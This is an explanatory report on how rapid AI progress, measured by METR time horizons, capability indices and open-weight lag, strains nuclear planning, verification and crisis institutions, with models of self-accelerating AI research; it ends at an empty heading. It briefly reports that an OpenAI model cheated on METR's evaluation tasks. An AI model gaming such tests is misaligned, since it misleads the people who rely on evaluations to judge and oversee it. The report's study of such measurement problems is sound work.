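# How Rapid AI Progress Affects the Institutions That Manage Nuclear Risk

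## What nuclear risk institutions do and how quickly they act

Nuclear risk institutions are the organisations, treaties and procedures that plan nuclear forces, secure them, verify limits and manage crises. Governments set up most of them during the Cold War, and most work on cycles of years or decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes much faster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, the best AI systems improve significantly from one month to the next, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. It is not obvious whether this difference in speed raises nuclear danger, because some nuclear institutions must act within minutes, others can take a decade, and a few are slow on purpose.

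### Nine arsenals and the logic of deterrence

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. They held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly assessment, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use. Militaries had deployed about 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. Nearly all the warheads on high alert belonged to Russia or the United States, which together hold about 83 per cent of the warheads in military stockpiles.

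Deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that any attacker would suffer unacceptable harm in return. The threat is credible only if a state could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, an ability called second-strike capability. States get it mainly by making some of their weapons hard to find. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, names submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers as the most survivable elements of a nuclear force. If a rival learned to locate them reliably, it might see a chance to strike first, and their owner, fearing this, might want to fire early. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, use the term strategic stability for a situation in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up its forces.

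### Four kinds of work

The first job is planning and commanding the forces. Planners decide which weapons a state needs, what it would target and when it might use them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists five functions that the Pentagon assigns to NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and keeping them ready. Some estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, put the American network at 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

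All of these systems must meet a requirement that officials call "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. These two goals conflict because every lock that blocks an unauthorised launch could also fail when the order is genuine. Other states organise the work differently, and most say little about it. Su and colleagues explain that in China the term NC3 refers primarily to software and applications for command and control, whereas the American definition covers the whole infrastructure.

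Verification means checking that states do what they have promised. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which use inspections, accounting and monitoring to detect the diversion of nuclear material. Most states without nuclear weapons have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the IAEA says it independently verifies that they comply. How quickly the agency aims to detect a diversion depends on how close the material is to being usable in a weapon. If it has not yet concluded that a state has no undeclared material, it aims to detect diversion within one month for material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation, three months if the same material is still inside spent fuel, and a year for material such as low-enriched uranium.

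States also monitor each other without permission, using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which treaties call national technical means. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, traces these to the American Vela Hotel satellites, which monitored the atmosphere for nuclear explosions, and adds that nobody ever drew a clear line between such systems and NC3. A third form of monitoring is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's network, which already operates although the treaty has not entered into force. Its stations detect ground tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles.

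Crisis communication keeps rivals talking when they most distrust each other. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, members of President Kennedy's advisory committee at times felt they were losing operational control of American nuclear forces. The crisis led to the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow. In 1987 the two governments added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, offices that notify each other of events such as missile launches. Both are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Hays judges that many such arrangements had declined by the 2000s, and SIPRI finds that some pairs of nuclear-armed states now lack strategic dialogue or direct communication.

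Negotiation produces the limits that the other institutions verify and plan around. The widest agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), commits them to pursue disarmament, and requires its other members not to acquire nuclear arms. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are outside it. The treaty's 191 parties review it every five years. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the latest conference considered four versions of a final document over four weeks and agreed on none of them. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, and the next is in 2031. The treaty's legal obligations remain in force, but New START, the last agreement limiting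 American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

### Measuring how late an institution is

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules and bodies meant to govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses this common term in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). An earlier chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), describes two results of this gap, with some problems left under increasingly obsolete rules and others without any meaningful oversight.

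An institution can be slow to notice a change or slow to respond once it has noticed. Response time covers only the second delay, from noticing the change to having a working countermeasure or rule in place. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) makes this distinction for AI-driven robots, and it also applies well to nuclear risk institutions. An agency that reacts quickly to everything it sees can still be far behind if it sees only a small share of what is happening. Liu counts a new enforceable obligation or a formal regulatory review as a response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations.

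Cortino and Murphy recount an example from the early Cold War. In 1957 the United States and Canada completed the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of 57 radar stations around the Arctic built to detect Soviet bombers. By then the Soviet Union had developed an intercontinental ballistic missile that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and the radars could not detect it. The United States noticed the problem almost immediately, but the Air Force did not finish its missile-warning radars until 1961, about four years later, even with a frightened public and plenty of money. The hotline took less time, opening in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban crisis, but it required only an agreement and a teleprinter circuit.

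The shortest deadlines are set by the flight time of a missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority, if the United States wanted to retaliate before an attack damaged its forces or command system, it would have to detect the attack, assess it, decide and launch within that time. Analysts disagree slightly about how much of it would be left for the president; the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, gives a somewhat longer figure than the brief. The longest timescales are those of aircraft and satellites that remain in use after the people who ordered them have retired.

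| What has to happen | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flight from Russia to the United States | About 30 minutes; perhaps half that from the sea | Congressional Research Service |
| President's decision during an attack | Under 10 minutes, or at most 12 | Congressional Research Service; Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Decision on nuclear use in a slower crisis | Days or weeks | Shanahan |
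| Detecting diverted nuclear material | 1 month to 1 year, by type of material | The IAEA's own goals |
| Review of the NPT | Every 5 years | United Nations |
| US Nuclear Posture Review | 8 years, then 4, between the last three (2010, 2018, 2022) | Congressional Research Service |
| Current renewal of US nuclear forces and command systems | Over 20 years: began more than a decade ago, with a new command aircraft due in the mid to late 2030s | Cortino and Murphy |
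| Move to a new generation of US missile-warning satellites | About 40 years (1970s to 2011) | Congressional Research Service |
| Service life of the E-6B, which relays orders to submarines | 49 years (1989 to 2038) | Congressional Research Service |

Even the regular intervals are not guaranteed. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, has ruled out a new Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which a US administration sets out its nuclear policy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*. The rows also depend on each other, since a president with ten minutes to decide has to rely on sensors chosen twenty or thirty years earlier.

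### Four ways to be overtaken

A plan can rest on an assumption that is no longer true, as happened with the Arctic radars and, more recently, with American satellites. The United States put its missile warning on a few large, expensive satellites in high orbit when planners could assume that satellites were safe from attack. China and Russia have since tested and deployed anti-satellite weapons, and Hays quotes General John Hyten, then the head of US Strategic Command, calling the warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". This kind of failure is hard to foresee because the equipment works normally and the mistake shows only when an opponent exploits it.

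Inspectors can miss evidence of secret nuclear activity. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) recounts the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had run an extensive secret weapons programme, part of it close to research sites the IAEA was already safeguarding. A year later, IAEA investigations revealed that North Korea was hiding information about how much nuclear material it had produced. How quickly an institution can respond hardly matters if it hasn't noticed the problem. But Iraq relied on concealment, not on technology that advanced faster than inspectors could adapt, so its case doesn't prove that faster technological progress makes such failures more likely.

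A leader can have too little time to judge whether a warning of nuclear attack is real. In 1979 a training tape, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip, generated false warnings of a Soviet attack and pushed American forces to a higher state of alert. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. The Congressional Research Service sets out both sides of the debate over prompt launch. Critics argue that a president who had responded to one of the false American warnings within thirty minutes would have started a global nuclear war. Defenders reply that presidents can always choose to wait and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. On either view, better information and a plan that does not require an answer within minutes would help a president in that position, but faster legislation or procurement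 would not.

Finally, a rule can become outdated while it is still in force. Some AI regulations impose duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when the model is answering, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may weaken the thresholds. Every developer may comply with such a rule even as models it was meant to cover fall below its threshold.

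### Falling behind, or slow for good reason

Many specialists conclude from these timescales that the institutions are falling behind. Daryl Kimball, who directs a Washington disarmament group, argues in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that political, diplomatic and legislative responses to AI are failing to keep pace, and that nuclear-weapon states have not held sustained talks on how to put even their shared principle of human control into practice. Cortino and Murphy, writing from within the defence debate, share this worry and argue that if the norms binding nuclear-armed states cannot keep up, even the most successful technical renewal will leave a command system that is dangerously unpredictable under stress. Waiting also has a drawback known as the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to shape before its consequences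 are known and hard to control once they are visible.

The opposing view starts from the delays that designers deliberately built into nuclear weapons. Most American warheads carry permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent arming without an authenticated code. Hays points out that the locks were meant to slow the process and give people a last chance to intervene. Two operators must act independently before a launch can proceed. Two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared, must confirm a warning of an attack. During the Cold War, the United States also kept the command that assessed warnings separate from the one that would have carried out a strike. The same reasoning applies to retaliation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes the option of absorbing an attack and striking back with the remaining forces.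 This gives a president more time and makes retaliation on a false alarm less likely, although any detonation on American soil would be a catastrophe. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one can want launch decisions to be slow and still want institutions to adapt quickly. Kimball wants both, and in the same article calls for quicker diplomacy and a move away from postures that rely on prompt retaliation.

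Before a satellite or network can become part of American nuclear command, it must pass certification, a formal process to ensure that it will work exactly as intended, even under attack. Strict certification keeps unproven software away from warning data, but it can also keep ageing equipment in service after the assumptions behind it have failed. Hays reports that the military is already deploying networks of many smaller satellites faster than anyone can work out how to certify them, so it is unclear how much weight a president's advisers should give a warning from a system not certified for that purpose.

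## How fast AI is improving and whether it speeds its own progress

Officials who certify a system for nuclear command assume it will stay roughly the same while they test it, but AI models rarely do. Researchers have two main ways to measure how fast the models improve: an index that combines many tests into one score, and the length of the tasks a model can complete. Neither was designed to measure military power, and the task measure has become much harder to interpret in 2026 because its tasks are now too easy for the models.

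### Two measures of speed

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, set a record of 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to the news site ProPakistani. Points on the index have no natural unit, but among models tested for both ECI and the length of task they can complete, about five points correspond to a doubling of the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

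An index that climbs in a straight line can describe abilities that grow exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen in a roughly straight line. A chess rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Many arguments about whether AI progress is linear or exponential are partly about which scale to use. Whether progress has accelerated also depends on the measure. Epoch AI found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improve two to three times faster than other models on three of the four measures it checked, and it found no acceleration on the fourth.

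*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) proposed the task-completion time horizon, which measures AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, now maintains the measure. It pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, so a model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes people two hours. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, which is usually much less. The human in the comparison is also closer to a new hire than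 to someone who knows the job.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the doubling time with a larger set of tasks and got 196.5 days for the whole series, but 130.8 days for models since 2023. The newest figure, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October, is 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158.

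However, METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 in its set take people 16 hours or more, and it calls any result above 16 hours unreliable. Metavert gives a range of 5 to 61 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In June, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR last added a model to its chart in May, so the 129-day figure covers progress up to the spring of 2026.

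### Doublings in a treaty cycle

The NPT's five-year review cycle lasts about 1,826 days. Dividing this by the doubling time in days gives the number of doublings between two conferences, and raising 2 to that number gives the growth factor.

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in five years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 days | Current estimate, fast end | 17.6 | about 190,000-fold |
| 129 days | Current estimate | 14.2 | about 18,000-fold |
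| 158 days | Current estimate, slow end | 11.6 | about 3,000-fold |
| 196.5 days | Whole series since 2019 | 9.3 | about 630-fold |
| 7 months | Original estimate of 2025 | 8.6 | about 380-fold |
| 2 years | A slower technology, for comparison | 2.5 | about 6-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time compound over a treaty cycle. The ends of METR's current range are less than two months apart, but they lead to results that differ by a factor of more than 60. The central estimate isn't believable as a forecast either, because it implies that a model that could do 12-hour tasks at one review conference could, at the next, do tasks that take a person more than a century of full-time work. It is hard to say what such a task would be, and nobody could measure how long a person takes to do it.

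The same trend produces much smaller changes over short periods. The time horizon grows by about 17 per cent in one month, which is the IAEA's shortest target for detecting a diversion. AI progress is unlikely to overtake an inspector between two visits, but it could well overtake the inspector's equipment and procedures, which may be many years old.

### Why a doubling on a benchmark is not a doubling of military value

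METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. Tracking a submarine depends on sensors, ocean conditions and an opponent who is trying to hide, so hours on a software benchmark can't be converted into a probability of finding one.

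Performance also drops when the work is less tidy. Naam compares the benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Some of this gap is an artefact, because an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than the general programmers METR timed. Even a hundredfold gap would close in seven doublings, or about two and a half years at the current pace METR measures. But Naam finds that the real-world figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

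The headline horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. At 80 per cent success, the horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter, according to Metavert's figures. METR doesn't publish one for 99 per cent, which would require many more tasks. Nuclear command systems must meet the always/never standard, so a model that fails one time in five is too unreliable for them, however long the tasks it can complete. An attacker looking for a flaw in a network can fail a hundred times and still succeed once. The same score can therefore overstate how useful AI is to the people who run a nuclear command system and understate how useful it is to someone trying to break in.

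Military value also tends to come in jumps. If a country keeps several submarines at sea, a rival that can find most of them still faces retaliation from the rest. The rival's sensors could improve many times over without removing that threat, and then a small further gain could let it find them all.

### How AI could speed up its own progress

All these trends might bend upwards if AI takes over the work of improving AI. I. J. Good described the possibility in 1965: a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The usual term is recursive self-improvement, though self-accelerating progress describes it more plainly. Ord sets out the mathematics, starting from a model of ordinary research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

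dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and dA/dt is how fast A improves. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is the return to effort, which is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects new progress. In Jones's model it is below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

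With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model is slower than exponential. Now suppose that AI does the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(λ+φ)

where c stands for δ × C^λ and stays constant if the supply of chips does. Better software now helps twice, as a stock of earlier ideas and as extra labour. What happens next depends on whether λ+φ is above or below 1.

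If λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, the exponent is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; the model would stop matching reality before then. With an exponent of exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. With an exponent of 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, so if the first takes a year, the eleventh takes four.

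Research also needs experiments, and those need chips. More chips for running AI researchers raise c, which speeds everything up but doesn't change the exponent. A shortage of chips for experiments lowers the exponent. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that effective effort is the square root of their product. If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling A raises effort by only about 41 per cent, and λ counts for half as much. The exponent in the example then falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and the process slows instead of accelerating. If extra labour were worth nothing without extra experiments, the exponent would fall to φ alone. Better software can counteract this by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Work that only people can do has much the same effect as a shortage of experiments, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main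 bottlenecks in its own research.

Ord also objects that this kind of model treats improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI company has to design and train a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term physicists also use for nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, and the curve never becomes vertical, however much each generation improves. The length of a cycle depends on what is being improved. Rewriting the software tools around a model can take seconds, while developing a better training process takes months and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. Ord thinks the fast cycles would soon run out of gains if the slow ones made no progress.

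On this account, progress would speed up as AI replaces human labour, then continue at a faster but steady exponential rate, and flatten out when it reached some ceiling. This growth would be less explosive than the equation suggests, but the difference may not help institutions much. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even with no change in the shape of the curve.

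The consequences could also spread well beyond AI research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. By contrast, the computing power used to train AI grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms and improvements after training each multiply its effect roughly threefold. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing training compute more than 30-fold a year. They argue that once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort will grow at closer to AI's pace, and a century of technological progress could happen in less than a decade.

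They illustrate this with nuclear history. If everything had happened ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision. But people wouldn't speed up along with technology, so in a second comparison technology keeps its historical pace and everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The analogy works better for institutions that must keep learning about new technology than for a crisis, since faster research doesn't automatically shorten a stand-off between two governments.

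### Evidence from inside the companies

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding its own progress comes from Anthropic. METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October 2026, then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI,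 but stressed that this share is very uncertain.

These findings call for caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. This only partly conflicts with METR's conclusion, because money also buys staff, data and experiments. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details could show others how to go faster, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

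Even a true doubling of speed would not be enough to determine the exponent in the equation. That would require checking whether the pace keeps rising as the software improves, after setting aside the effect of extra chips and staff. Ord makes the more general point that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion in AI progress.

Figures on code output are more striking but less informative. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing over 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its products and systems, Tom's Hardware reported. Engineers were contributing eight times as many lines per day as before, but Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) tried to convert the eightfold increase into a gain in research output. In one version, which assumed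 that AI mostly speeds up less important code, it estimated that researchers were about 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive. METR listed reasons why even this could be too high, such as AI writing longer code for the same job. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

Two experiments suggest where AI helps most. In a recurring Anthropic test, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and an unreleased model reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. METR set a harder test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve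 on that, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. The contrast between the experiments looks like the effect that φ describes, where gains are large while easy ideas remain and small after people have used them up. Newer models may do better.

Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown. Fortune (2026) reported that people still set OpenAI's research priorities, and that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. METR heard that at Anthropic, too, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

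### How far forecasts disagree

In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047 (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Expected dates have since moved much closer. In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected an AI system to first pass a specified set of tests for general AI in about mid-2030. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

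These forecasts are not all about the same event, since AI could automate most AI research years before it outperformed people at nearly everything. Todd's forecast also extrapolates from one company's data. Recent forecasters seem to have underestimated how much AI would help its developers and overestimated how independently it would work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Naam, however, calculates that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real-world tasks that AI can now complete.

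On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Anthropic had said earlier in the year that it would slow down only if its leading rivals verifiably did the same.

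### What a nuclear planner can infer

Planners can safely assume that AI will change a great deal within a single treaty cycle or force review. Even the two-year doubling time in the table, which is far slower than anything METR has measured, means sixfold growth in five years. Any plan that assumes AI cannot do something therefore needs to record when that assumption was made and set a schedule for rechecking it.

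The order in which AI gains abilities is also somewhat predictable. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments are expensive. In nuclear forces, AI will therefore probably affect software, codes and the analysis of existing data before it produces new sensors or missile defences, which someone has to build and test.

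Published results probably lag behind the models the leading companies have internally. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic was clearest in models the company had not released, and METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated it. A government that relies on public benchmarks is assessing an earlier stage of the technology and cannot tell how far behind it is.

Comparing rivals is even harder. Cold War planners could count missile silos in satellite photographs. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted this way, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about which of them is ahead.

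None of the measures shows when AI will gain a particular military ability. Ord notes that the time horizon could rise to infinity just because a model had become perfectly reliable at the routine computer tasks in the test. A defence ministry that wants to know whether AI can pick out a submarine in sonar data will have to test that ability directly, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop is getting shorter.

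## How quickly AI capabilities spread between countries and companies

Governments need to know who else can use the best AI models, as well as what those models can do. The first step in the spread of a capability is access, which means being able to obtain it, for example by downloading a model or paying for an account. The second is adoption, which means using it reliably in an organisation's real work. The third is use in nuclear-related work, which most states keep secret. Researchers can date access to within a few months, but the evidence on adoption is much rougher, and for several nuclear-armed states there is almost none on nuclear-related use.

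### How many months behind

Most estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Nearly all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag also roughly measures how far China trails the United States. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found a lag of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. If five points correspond to one doubling of task length, as Naam estimated, the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open models could.

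Others have measured the lag differently. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, ran its own tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures hacking ability. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, fitted a curve to METR's task lengths, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The newest figures come from the engineer Sebastian Raschka. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarises his work in Japanese.

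| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, many benchmarks | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
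| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | 3 December 2026 | General ability, on an index that stays fixed | 93 days |

Some of the disagreement about how far models lag behind the leaders comes from how people measure the lag. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) takes the best open-weight model available each day, finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counts the days since. Scores have wide margins of error, so a slightly lower score counts as a match, which shortens the measured lag. The choice of reference model can matter even more. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025. Kimi's lag is therefore eight months measured from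 GPT-5's release but five months measured from Gemini 3 Pro's.

Estimates of the lag also depend on which tests are used. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI, which committed to its tests in advance and included two that were not public, found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old. V4 Pro almost equalled the best American model in mathematics, but scored 44 per cent against that model's 78 per cent on a private software test, and 32 per cent against 71 per cent on hacking. *How far behind are open models?* reports that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag may be larger on private tests because developers tune their models towards public questions, or because those questions leak into the training data.

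To combine results from different tests, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. By this measure the best American model had more than twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. "Eight months behind" can sound like near parity, but eight months is a long time when models improve this quickly.

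In July 2026 another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, did so well on general rankings that Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the lead of six to 12 months American officials had counted on might be gone. A week later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the model trailed the leading American models. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the leading American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of writing attack code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, but the simulation had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, weakly protected networks.

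In Raschka's figures, the lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the date of measurement. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and it will keep growing by a day every day until one does. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that this kind of figure shows when closed models passed a given level, and that the best closed model may since have moved much further ahead.

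Many people who download a large model cannot run it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's suggested set-up uses 64 or more specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. A state or a large company can therefore expect to run something close to today's best model within months, while a small group with its own equipment may need about a year.

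Whether the lag is three months or eight makes little difference to most nuclear institutions, because both are short compared with a five-year treaty cycle or a procurement programme. But the length matters a great deal to people defending computer networks. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the same safeguards.

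### How capabilities spread

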